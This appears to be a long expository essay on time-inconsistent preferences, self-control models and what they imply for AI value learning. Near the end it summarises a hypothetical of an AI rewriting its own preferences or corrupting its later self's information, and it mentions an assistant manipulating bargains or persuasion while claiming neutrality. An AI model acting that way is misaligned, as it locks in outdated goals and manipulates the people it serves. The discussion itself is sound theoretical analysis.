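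The ranking cannot contain a loop. If it did, a person facing a menu of every option in the loop would have nothing to choose, because each option ranks below another on the menu and so would never be chosen from it. But people always end up with something. This proof works only if the choice from the full menu counts. If only the smoker's three choices between pairs counted, his loop would remain, and he could still be money-pumped.

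If a person picks an option from a menu in a situation that counts, the ranking also never places anything else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked, because putting x above y when the person has sometimes chosen y over x would treat that choice as a mistake. A designer who wants to rank more pairs therefore has to disregard some of the person's choices.

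### How large the gaps can become

The main objection is that the ranking often gives no answer, because a single contrary choice leaves two options unranked. O'Donoghue and Rabin had rejected their stricter test for the same reason. Bernheim and Rangel concede that their ranking can be extremely coarse when a person's choices conflict severely.

They illustrate this with the quasi-hyperbolic model. Take someone who counts everything after today at 95% of its value and otherwise barely discounts at all. In single choices between 100 on day 30 and X on day 31, this person is nearly consistent, and X ranks above the 100 once it exceeds about 105. But people also make decisions in stages, and Bernheim and Rangel first count every possible sequence of stages. Under their theorem, X then ranks above the 100 only if

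0.95³¹ × X > 0.95 × 100

which requires X to exceed about 466.

To see why, let X be 400. On day 0, the person can lock in the 100 or keep the claim to the 400, which someone will offer to buy on every later day. On day 30, the 400 is worth 380 to them, so they will sell for slightly more than 380. On day 29, they foresee this sale and value it at 361, so they will sell for slightly more than 361. Repeating this step back to day 1, we find that they will sell for about 86, which is worth about 82 on day 0. The 100 is worth 95 on day 0, so they lock it in. The sophisticated film-goer saw the worst film by the same reasoning. Probably nobody will ever face this series of offers, but the 100 and the 400 are unranked because the person would choose the 100 if they did.

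One repair is to count only decisions made all at once, not in stages, on the ground that a single decision expresses a single point of view. This ranks many pairs of options that were left unranked, but it can favour the person's earliest preferences. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when someone is spreading a sum of money over many years, the only plan that no other plan outranks is the one the person likes best on the first day. The person can choose between plans with different first-day spending only on that day, so no later choice contradicts the first. In the example with 100 and X, nothing happens on the first day under either option, so the later choices still count and the conflict remains.

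### Discarding choices made under misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel's main remedy is to discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit, so an evaluator can set that choice aside and rely on choices they make when paying attention to the traffic.

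The same economists had earlier applied this idea to drug addiction. They cited evidence that repeated use damages the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They concluded that evaluators should disregard choices made near those cues and rely on choices made away from them, such as advance commitments. A similar finding about the person with k = 1 would narrow the range of unranked amounts. If evidence showed that they misjudged their options whenever the 100 was nine days away or less, the remaining choices would leave only amounts between about 103 and 109 unranked, so the 110 would rank above the 100.

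Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that someone still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and that a record of preferences cannot settle this. They are right that the remedy depends on outside judgement, but Bernheim and Rangel limit that judgement by requiring an evaluator to show that the person overlooked or misread something. The evaluator can also test a disputed case by calculating the ranking with and without it. If the ranking stays the same, the dispute doesn't matter. Such a judgement is easier to check than the restaurant model's assumption that impatience is a fault.

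The remedy works better for ignorance than for temptation, so it covers Fred's mistake about the boxes but not Alice's lapse. To discard her choice, a designer would have to argue that temptation distorts her view of her options. The designer may then be presenting an opinion about what she ought to want as a claim about how her brain works.

Armstrong would resolve the conflict using the person's meta-preferences. Bernheim and Rangel reject a version of this in which the person chooses which of her choices should count. They argue that she would have to decide this before the moment of temptation, so it would be another decision made in advance and could not impartially settle whether decisions made in advance are better. Their argument is convincing about choices, but it leaves out useful evidence from what people say while they are tempted. A smoker may say, with a cigarette in his hand,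 that he wishes he did not want it.

Bernheim and Rangel are also wary of counting a person's choices and siding with the majority. Counting the person's preference at each date favors the long-term preference, because most dates are far from the temptation, but counting the occasions on which people actually decide may favor the short-term one. The less frequent choice may also be the well-informed one.

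### When the person has no preference at any time

The person choosing between 100 and 150 has a definite preference every day, but those preferences conflict, which leaves a gap in the ranking. In other cases, a person considers two options carefully and never prefers either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite empirical studies as evidence that real people's preferences have such gaps, which would make any utility function an approximation at best.

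They also argue that a rational agent, human or artificial, doesn't need complete preferences. It can avoid money pumps with a precaution like the smoker's, by refusing any swap for something it ranks below an option it has already given up.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains how to tell such a gap from a tie, using the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Suppose he prefers neither option, and then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. If the options had been tied, this small improvement would make him prefer joining. If he still has no preference, the options were incommensurable, meaning that neither was better and they were not equal.

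The pairs that Bernheim and Rangel leave unranked pass the same test. The 150 on day 31 is unranked against the 100. Raising it to 151 makes it better but still leaves it unranked against the 100, so the 150 and the 100 are not equal. The test cannot show whether the person wavers or has no preference. A system has to distinguish these cases, because asking at another time will get a different answer from someone who wavers, but probably no firmer answer from Sartre's student, who has no preference.

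Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise incommensurable options. Most combine their objectives into a single score, so every pair of options is either ranked or equal. Others list every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another, but this list mixes hard choices with easy ones. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since the cake is better in one respect.

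If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking about it. A value-learning program that treats every choice as evidence of a preference will record all three the same way.

As a possible solution, Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring functions that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If the same option scores highest on all of them, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the agent treats the choice as hard. Here is an example with two functions, one giving value for money 50% of the weight and the other 60%.

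| City | Value for money | Architecture | Score at 50% | Score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Lisbon with a small discount | 8.5 | 4 | 6.25 | 6.7 |

The functions disagree about Lisbon and Barcelona both before and after the discount, as the test for incommensurability requires. They agree on Lisbon only when its value for money exceeds 9. The scheme suggests that the problem is using a single set of weights, not optimisation itself. Wang did not build or test it, and someone would have to decide which weights are reasonable for a given person. The agent will miss hard choices if the range of weights is too narrow and will have no preference about anything if it is too wide.

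Chatbots are a separate case because they can already say that a choice is hard. Wang regards such statements as predictions of what people would say and doubts that they can be reliable, since records of behaviour rarely distinguish a hard choice from a tie. But an accurate prediction would be enough for an assistant that only gives advice.

### What to do about a hard choice

Wang considers three ways a system could respond once it has recognised a hard choice: hand the choice to a human, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives to resolve it. The philosopher Ruth Chang favours handing the choice to a human. Wang replies that a self-driving car cannot stop to ask its passenger about every trade-off between speed and comfort. Picking arbitrarily is fine when choosing between two holiday destinations but seems wrong for Sartre's student. Wang thinks that no current system can revise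 its objectives as people do, and that building one that can may be too dangerous.

An assistant that serves one person usually has time to ask. It should offer the would-be emigrant both options and explain what they would give up with each, because this overrides no preference and leaves room to form one. If the person then decides to go, the assistant should help, but it should not conclude that they had valued security above freedom all along.

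Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that would make this possible, such as a separate score for each value, or a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value they hold, weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and acts on a ranking that may have gaps. The model describes how people decide, but it doesn't cover what an assistant should do about a gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base that on the standards of a good assistant rather than on the user's preferences. Wang objects that such standards can conflict in the same way. A good assistant should respect a user's decisions and also look after the user's interests, and when the user reaches for a cigarette, there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other.

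### Recording the reasons behind a choice

Edelman and colleagues think the trouble starts with the information that preferences leave out. A ranking can record that someone puts honesty above tact, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record people's values together with the reasons for them and the connections between them. The proposal also restricts what can count as a value. In one version, values are criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them as more than a means to something else, so wealth would not qualify. The restriction is meant to exclude addictions, fads and social pressure.

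In one method they describe, a chatbot interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks people what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, rather than which outcome they favour. They might mention kindness or support, and people who disagree about abortion might still agree on these.

A person's reasons can sometimes help rank options that their conflicting choices leave unranked. When honesty and tact conflict, Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person one is talking to, that explains when each should come first. They would therefore have an assistant ask about reasons, but they warn that clarifying questions only postpone the difficulty if the system has no standard for an adequate answer.

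They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. It also relies on outside judgement, because the designers decide what can count as a value before anyone has answered a question. People can also be wrong about their reasons, as Fred was about why he wanted to kill Steve.

A system can still check the reasons a person gives. Suppose the person who resolves to exercise says at bedtime that she wants energy for her children, and at six in the morning that she needs more sleep to get through the day. Both reasons concern having enough energy, so the assistant could wake her after a good night and let her sleep after a bad one. If she says every morning that she slept badly, it can check her sleep tracker. If she says only that the bed is warm, the designers' definition of a value will determine whether wanting to stay in a warm bed counts as one.

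## Ainslie's model: self-control as bargaining between successive selves

The person in the warm bed may settle her conflict without an assistant. Many people who hate getting up at six do it most mornings, with nobody watching and no penalty for staying in bed. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied impulsive choice since the 1970s, explains this as a truce among a person's successive selves. Each self would like to give in today and have the later ones resist, and willpower is the arrangement that stops them all from giving in. If he is right, a value-learning system that sees her get up is seeing the terms of that truce, which may match neither her bedtime preference nor her morning one.

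In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (2003), Ainslie and Monterosso propose an internal market in which habits that lead to different rewards compete to control what a person does. Many psychologists instead picture self-control as an executive that stands above a person's motives and picks among them. Ainslie and Monterosso ask where such an executive would get its power if the person was too weak to resist in the first place.

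People can protect a distant reward by acting before a nearer one tempts them. A dieter buys only healthy food, so that a late-night binge would mean a trip to the shops. Some pigeons that always take a small amount of food now over a larger amount later will, if given the chance, peck a key beforehand that removes the small option. Ainslie and Monterosso regard such tactics as ways of avoiding the need for willpower. Their explanation of willpower itself starts with what happens when a person adds up a series of rewards.

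### Why a series of choices favours waiting

Suppose a man with k = 1 per day can have 60 now or 100 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 100 is worth 100/2 = 50 to him, so he takes the 60. If someone had asked him more than half a day earlier, he would have chosen the 100. Now suppose the same offer comes every five days, and he has to choose once for the whole series.

| Offers decided together | Value of taking every 60 | Value of taking every 100 |
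|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

With four offers he still prefers the small rewards, and with five he prefers the large ones. Today's offer counts against waiting by 10. Each later offer counts in favour of waiting, because he prefers the 100 while both rewards are still some way off. The second offer adds 4.3 and the next three add 2.9, 2.1 and 1.7, for a total of 11.0, just enough to outweigh the 10.

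This bundling doesn't help someone who discounts exponentially. With a daily discount factor of 0.5, the first choice is the same, 60 against 50. Adding more offers multiplies both sides by the same sum, 1 + 0.5⁵ + 0.5¹⁰ and so on, so five offers are worth 61.9 against 51.6 and the ratio is still six to five. Bundling does work with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If he halves the value of everything after today and discounts no further, two offers are enough to reverse his choice, since 60 + 30 is less than 50 + 50.

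### How one lapse predicts the next

In ordinary life nobody makes a smoker choose once for a whole series. He decides about tonight's cigarette tonight and about tomorrow's tomorrow. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that this puts his successive selves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet they all do worse if everyone defects. The five offers have this structure. Here is what the series is worth to today's self:

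| | Later selves wait | Later selves take the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's self waits | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Today's self takes the 60 | 93.0 | 82.1 |

Whatever the later selves do, today's self gains 10 by taking the 60. But if every self reasons this way, today's self gets 82.1 when it could have had 83.0.

The selves can cooperate because a person predicts his future behaviour from his present behaviour. If he gives in today, he has reason to expect that he will give in next time. A personal rule, such as "I don't smoke", makes this link explicit by turning each choice into a test of whether the rule still holds. Suppose he thinks his later selves will wait with probability p if he waits today, and with probability q if he doesn't. Waiting costs him 10 today, and having the later selves wait is worth 11.0 to him, so the rule holds if

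(p − q) × 11.0 > 10

which requires p − q to be more than 0.91. With only five offers in view, he has to believe that a single lapse would almost certainly end the rule. If he looks ahead to ten offers, the later rewards at stake come to 16.3 and the gap needs to be only 0.61.

Ainslie and Monterosso use a thought experiment to show that self-control depends on the link between present and future choices. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that he is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. Refusing tonight's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead says he will never smoke again after today, tonight's cigarette seems harmless. In both cases he smokes, because tonight's choice doesn't affect whether he smokes later (p equals q).

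A naive person is in the second position without any angel. He is sure he will wait next time, so he expects the 93.0, takes the 60, and makes the same mistake five days later. Reminding him of future occasions could weaken his self-control, because he may see them as chances to make up for today.

A rule also differs from a binding choice because it needs an open-ended series of choices. If the man knew there would be only five offers, then at the second only four would remain, too few to make waiting worthwhile. At the last offer, he would have no later selves to consider. Rules against smoking or overeating avoid this problem because the person can always expect to be tempted again.

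### Experiments with students, rats and smokers

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on college students in 2001, using money in one experiment and food in another. In one condition, students chose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one once a week for five weeks. In another condition, they made one decision in the first week that fixed all five rewards. Students chose the larger rewards more often when one decision covered all five, as the hyperbolic formula predicts.

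In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found the same effect in eight rats. One lever gave sugar water immediately, in amounts that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other always gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions, a press delivered the chosen reward once, and in others it delivered the reward three times at six-second intervals. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when it came in threes, and the difference was statistically significant in both halves of the 72-session experiment. The result supports the idea that animals add up discounted rewards, but it isn't evidence about personal rules, because rats presumably don't make resolutions.

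In these experiments, a bundle of five rewards was also a larger total, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. To remove this flaw, Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, kept the totals fixed at $500 for the earlier option and $1,000 for the later one, and split them into one, three or nine payments. They recruited 252 people online and excluded 30 who had failed attention checks from the main analysis. With single payments, the typical person valued the two options equally when the $1,000 was 266 days away. With three payments the delay rose to 443 days for each payment, and with nine it rose to 715.

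The money was hypothetical, which is a weakness in a study of temptation. The hyperbolic formula predicted the average effect well but was much less accurate for individuals, where the standard deviation of its errors was equivalent to a factor of about eight in the delay. A system that estimated someone's k from single choices could not rely on that estimate to predict how the person would respond to a bundle.

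Bundling by an experimenter also differs from a rule that people impose on themselves. A closer test is to leave people free to choose each time and only suggest that today's choice predicts their later ones. Kirby and Guastello tried this too, and it increased patience less than a binding decision did. Stein and Madden note that the effect was significant for food but not for money. In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues made the same suggestion to 30 smokers facing four choices two weeks apart, and the smokers became significantly more patient about money. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, counted four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results.

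*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports a later experiment with 302 smokers. Bundling increased the weight they gave to delayed losses more than the weight they gave to delayed gains, which is relevant to smoking because its main harms are delayed.

The evidence for bundling is therefore fairly good, but there is little evidence that people maintain personal rules by treating lapses as precedents. Ainslie and Monterosso concede that controlled experiments probably cannot study a process in which people's predictions about their own behavior keep changing that behavior. They rely instead on thought experiments, such as the angel, and on how well the account fits what clinicians observe.

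### How rules harden into compulsions

Some of those clinical observations describe people with too much self-control. When a choice matters mainly as a precedent, a person stops judging it by what it will bring. A dieter, for example, may argue with himself about whether a sandwich broke his diet, and become stricter than his health requires because he fears later deciding that he broke it.

Rules also make lapses more damaging. After weeks without smoking, one cigarette lowers the smoker's confidence that he will abstain, and that confidence was his main reason to resist the next one. To save the general rule, a person may make an exception for the circumstances in which he failed. A dieter might decide, for example, that he can't stop a doughnut binge once it has begun. From then on, each binge leads him to expect that he won't stop the next one either. He also has a motive not to notice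 lapses, and Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that this is how people who "eat like a bird" gain weight.

Another problem is that rules work best on things people can count. It is easier to tell whether you spent money or ate a biscuit than whether you were good company. So a person who relies heavily on rules will tend to protect their savings and calorie limits even when this harms their friendships and moods. Ainslie and Monterosso think that misers and many people with anorexia are trapped this way. They write that most people with anorexia began with a real eating problem and discovered how powerful successful dieting made them feel.

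Some people with strict rules seem to want to break them even when temptation is not close. Ainslie and Monterosso describe patients who stop taking a drug that makes alcohol sickening several days before they plan to drink, or who bring bottles to a rehabilitation programme for later use. A hyperbolic discounter gives in when the drink is near, but these patients prepare while it is still far off, which suggests that part of their long-term interest lies in escaping a rule that has made sober life too restricted.

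Ainslie and Monterosso still have a standard of rationality, which they call the longest-range interest. It is what a person would choose from the greatest distance in time and be glad of in the end. In the hyperbolic formula, this is the undiscounted ranking that Evans and colleagues used for Alice. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that stricter rules don't always serve this interest. A person can misjudge it when making long-term plans, and an occasional binge may serve it better than unbroken sobriety under a rule that deprives her of everything else.

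They also insist that a plan is good only if the person's later selves will carry it out. Someone might be happiest if she bought an exercise bike and rode it, but she will be worst off if she buys it and doesn't ride it. Ainslie adds in *A Selectionist View of the Ego* that neither better information nor greater freedom necessarily serves a person's longest-range interest. This is a problem for extrapolation, since a better-informed self's advice is useful only if the real person can follow it.

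### Rival models and whose welfare they count

Economists have proposed other models of self-control, which differ in what they count as the person's welfare. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin compare a person to a firm. A planner cares about the person's whole life, while each of a series of doers cares only about the present moment. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending or limit what the doer can spend. Welfare is whatever the planner tries to maximise, so the doers' pleasures count only as much as the planner values them. Similarly, models of people who watch more videos than they would like often split the viewer into two systems.

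Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer do without separate selves. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), a person has a single, stable ranking of menus, and a menu can be worse because it contains a temptation that she resists. Their formula for the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u is how good an option is without temptation and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the cafe scores 10 on u and 0 on v for Alice, while doughnuts score 4 on u and 5 on v. If only the cafe is available, the menu is worth 10. If both are available, she still goes to the cafe, because 10 + 0 beats 4 + 5, but the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5. Resisting the doughnuts cost her 5. If they had scored 8 on v, she would have given in, since 4 + 8 beats 10.

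Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) comes closest to Ainslie's account. It also answers the objection that resisting temptation today only to get evidence that you will resist tomorrow looks like wishful thinking. In their model, people are unsure how strong their willpower is and forget how strongly they were tempted in the past, so they judge themselves by what they did. Today's choice therefore actually influences later ones, because it changes what the later selves believe.

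A simplified version shows how this could produce the gap between p and q. Suppose the man with the offers thinks he is equally likely to be strong-willed, in which case he waits 95% of the time, or weak-willed, in which case he waits 5% of the time. After waiting once, he should expect to wait on 90.5% of later occasions, and after a lapse, on 9.5%. This gap of 0.81 is enough to sustain the rule if he looks ahead to ten offers, but not if he looks ahead to only five. The gap shrinks if he expects to forget the lapse or explain it away. Bénabou and Tirole judge welfare from a point before the temptations begin and find, as Ainslie did, that people can follow rules that are too strict for their own good.

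These differences matter when an assistant plans a route. Suppose it can take Alice to the cafe by a street with no doughnut shop, and she would have eaten at the cafe anyway. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, this route makes her better off by 5, though nobody could tell that from a record of her lunches. Thaler and Shefrin's planner avoids whatever guilt or effort it would have needed to control the doer. On Bénabou and Tirole's view, and on Ainslie's, the route may deprive her of evidence that she can resist doughnuts, which she will need when the assistant isn't there.

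A learner can't tell which model is right from the restaurant she picks. It would have to observe her choosing between menus in advance, for instance whether she pays to avoid the shop. But treating that choice as decisive would again favour decisions made in advance, which Bernheim and Rangel objected to.

### Adding up the selves' utilities or bargaining between them

Ainslie's truce need not be fair or efficient. A smoker's selves could settle on no cigarettes, one after dinner, or a pack every Saturday, and any of these might hold if each self expected the others to keep to it. A designer who wanted to represent the selves fairly would need a rule for choosing among the possible truces.

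One such rule is a weighted sum of the selves' utilities, similar to Armstrong's synthesis. Another is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the option that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over a fallback, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. The following scores are for a smoker's evening self and the next morning's self.

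| Cigarettes tonight | Evening self | Morning self | Sum | Product of gains, first fallback | Product of gains, second fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | Not acceptable | 0 |
| One | 5 | 9 | 14 | Not acceptable | 15 |
| Two | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 | Not acceptable |
| Twenty | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Not acceptable |

In the first fallback, he smokes the whole pack outside in the cold, which scores 6 for the evening self and 0 for the morning self. The evening self will not accept less than 6, so the selves settle on two cigarettes. In the second, he throws the pack away at breakfast and resents the waste, which scores 0 for the evening self and 6 for the morning self, so they settle on one cigarette. The selves want the same things in both cases, so the bargain changes only because the consequence of disagreement does.

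With equal weights, the sum is highest for one cigarette whatever the fallback, but like Armstrong's synthesis, it depends on the scales. If the designer doubles every evening score, the sum for two cigarettes rises to 21, ahead of 20 for the pack and 19 for one. Nash's solution stays the same, because doubling one party's scores doubles every product. The designer therefore has to justify either a common scale, to use the sum, or a fallback, to use Nash's solution.

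Justifying a fallback is difficult because the two selves never meet. Without a truce, the outcome depends on which self has the cigarettes and when, and an assistant can change that. If it offers to lock the pack away at breakfast, it moves the fallback in the morning self's favour, and the supposedly fair bargain shifts the same way. An assistant that set its own fallback could get almost any compromise it liked while claiming to be neutral.

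*Humans are not agents* raises a related worry about persuasion. It describes a hypothetical person who is undecided between short-term and long-term preferences and will permanently adopt the advice of the first philosopher they talk to. Whoever arranges which philosopher they meet first decides which preferences they adopt, and an AI that helps people while learning their preferences would have many opportunities to arrange such meetings.

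### What a learner would get wrong

Neither Ainslie nor the economists were writing about value learning, so the implications for it are inferences. The main one is that an apparent taste for abstinence may be an equilibrium between the selves. Suppose a system watches the man with k = 1 wait for the 100 ten times in a row. If it treats each choice separately, it will conclude that k is below 0.67, or that the 60 is worth less than 50 to him. Both conclusions are false, though either would predict his behaviour correctly for as long as the rule lasts.

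The error would show when the system acted. If it estimated k at 0.5, it would value tomorrow's 100 at 66.7 and calculate that taking the 60 just once would lose him only 6.7. It might suggest a small treat after a hard week. But if the treat convinced him that his rule was broken, he could also take the 60 at the next nine offers. A system that learned from those lapses would raise its estimate of k, even though his impatience had not changed.

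A learner could look for signs that a person is following a rule. After accepting a cigarette at a wedding, someone who simply dislikes smoking will carry on as before, while someone who abstains by rule may relapse. The rule-follower is also more likely to give in when a choice seems isolated, such as on a trip abroad. An exception with a clear boundary, such as birthdays, is probably safer than one made up under temptation, because giving in on a birthday doesn't suggest that the person will give in the next day.

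The learner also has to know what the rule is. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers do not regard choosing an indulgent food over a healthy one as a failure of self-control. They see a choice as a failure only if it conflicts with a long-term goal and they expect to regret it. An assistant that recorded every doughnut as a lapse would wrongly infer that some people's preferences conflict.

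An assistant also should not enforce every rule it finds. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports one scholar's view that a data fiduciary, meaning someone entrusted with a person's data, may have a duty to correct the person's inconsistent preferences and be more patient than she is. But extra patience would make matters worse if her rule has become a compulsion. It is a warning sign of compulsion if she plans a lapse several days ahead, or if she complains, when no temptation is near, that the rule has taken over her life. An assistant that notices either sign should ask her about the rule before helping her keep it.

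Help can also backfire when the rule is a good one. Ainslie and Monterosso compare an outsider who favours one side of an inner conflict too openly to a foreign power that intervenes in a civil war and drives the moderates to the other side. They also argue that outside enforcement, including contracts that bind a person in advance, can weaken willpower by making the person's own rule unnecessary. When a university adds proctors to an exam that had relied on an honour system, students may replace "don't cheat" with "don't get caught". For someone who cannot resist at all, Ainslie and Monterosso recommend complete protection first and then a gradual return of control. For example, an assistant could block a gambling site for a month, then allow short visits as long as the user kept to her own limit.

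### An AI that discounts like a person

A learner that correctly inferred someone's discounting could still be wrong to adopt it. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI as capable as people across most tasks) whose builders took its utility function from human brains. If the AGI copied hyperbolic discounting, it could not trust its later self to carry out its plans.

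In their example, the agent has k = 1 and learns on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 30 is worth 10 and the 16 is worth 8, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15, so it will take the 16. Unlike most people, an AI might be able to rewrite its preferences before Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could replace the weight 1/(1 + t) on a reward t periods away with

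1 / (1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, exactly as on Monday. The rewrite makes Monday's view permanent. If the AI were acting for a person, it would go on serving that view after the person had changed their mind for good.

An AI that could not rewrite itself might try to control its later self by other means. Miller and Yampolskiy mention reducing the later self's intelligence or corrupting its information so that it would defer to the earlier plan. Ainslie's account suggests a less drastic option, which is for the AI to treat each decision as a precedent. If the same choice came every week, two choices would be enough to make it wait, since taking the 16 both times is worth 18.0 on the first Tuesday and waiting both times is worth 18.3. A program that uses the same procedure every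 week also has better reason than a smoker to expect its later choices to match today's.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue on purely theoretical grounds that a utility function that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. That doesn't follow, since training may make some ways of discounting more likely than others. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this claim. They urge programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose one with time-consistent preferences. Programmers can follow that advice and still have the AI model its user's hyperbolic discounting, because the AI can predict when a person will be tempted without discounting the same way itself.

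## Commitment contracts: when an earlier decision binds a later one

Nobody enforces a personal rule of the type Ainslie describes, but people can also ask a bank, a doctor or a phone to hold them to a decision. Such a request looks like good evidence for a value-learning system, because someone who expected to agree with her later choices would have no reason to restrict them. Bernheim and Rangel objected to concluding from this that a system should serve the preference she wants to protect, since a decision made in advance is still only a decision made at one time. Field experiments raise a more practical doubt about whether the people who sign these contracts have the problem that the contracts are meant to solve.

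### Savings, cigarettes and phones

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a new savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or a sum and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients got nothing extra for accepting the restriction. The bank offered the account to 710 clients, and 202 (28%) opened one.

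The clients had earlier answered two hypothetical questions. One offered 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and the other offered 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 26% chose the 200 in the first question but the 300 in the second. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, as one would expect of sophisticated agents. For men the difference was 4.6 points and not statistically significant.

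After a year, clients offered the account had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos more than a control group, or about 80% of what they had held at the start, though the estimate is imprecise. A third group received the same encouraging visit from the bank's marketers but no offer of the account. Average savings did not differ significantly between this group and the clients offered the account, but those clients were more likely to have increased their savings at all, which suggests that the restriction helped.

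Once an account reached its chosen date, the client was free to withdraw the money. Of 110 accounts that had reached that date, clients renewed 109 and left the money there, so the later self agreed with the earlier one. They may have given up little by renewing, though, because half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

Some clients may have wanted protection from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered the account. A woman who locks her savings away from her husband may have no inner conflict, in which case a system would be wrong to infer one.

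That explanation is less plausible for the contract in Giné, Karlan and Zinman's *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), because it penalised only the signer's own smoking. Smokers deposited money at the same bank for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave the money to charity. Of 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. On average they deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

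Six months after the contracts ended, the bank tested everyone it could find, with a day or two's notice and no deposits at stake. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how one counts people who were not tested. In the control group, between 8.9% and 14.7% passed.

This effect looks too large to come from the contract alone. In the largest of three rounds of recruitment, nine of the 49 signers passed the later test. Even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, they account for only a little over half of the difference between the groups in that round. The rest must be chance or an effect of the offer on people who refused it, which Giné and colleagues mention as a possibility. They also disclose that Karlan ran a company selling commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

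Two-thirds of the signers failed the test at six months and lost their deposits, although 74% had predicted that they would quit within that time. They seem to have known they needed help but overestimated how much this contract would help. Those who failed made about seven deposits each, compared with 21 for those who passed, which implies that many had stopped adding to the stake well before the test.

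Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied a restriction with no fine. According to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), some of the 1,933 participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phones, which they usually could not override at once. Nearly four in five of them set limits that restricted their use, and use of the apps fell by about 16% over twelve weeks. Take-up was much higher than for the bank's contracts, probably because a limit costs nothing to set and someone who regrets it can choose a looser one for later days.

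Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The model counts use as a self-control problem if it exceeds what the person wanted in advance. The estimate therefore measures how far people depart from their earlier preference, but it doesn't establish that the earlier preference is right.

### People who sign up for opposite goals

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less, in an experiment with 1,248 people. The contracts penalised anyone who missed the target and paid nothing extra to anyone who met it. A contract for more visits should appeal to someone who expects to be lazy. Many people signed one, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also accepted a contract for fewer visits, which should appeal to almost nobody.

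Self-control can hardly explain both choices. Carrera and colleagues argue that people make large random errors when they value unfamiliar contracts. Suppose a contract would make everyone worse off by $5, but a third of people overestimate its value by $10, a third underestimate it by $10, and the rest judge it correctly. The third who overestimate it will sign, though it benefits nobody. People may also accept because they feel that the person offering the contract expects it, or because signing feels virtuous.

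Other results from the gym experiment support this interpretation. People whose choices showed more time inconsistency were hardly more likely to sign a contract. When the experimenters gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. The simple theory of sophisticated agents predicts a rise.

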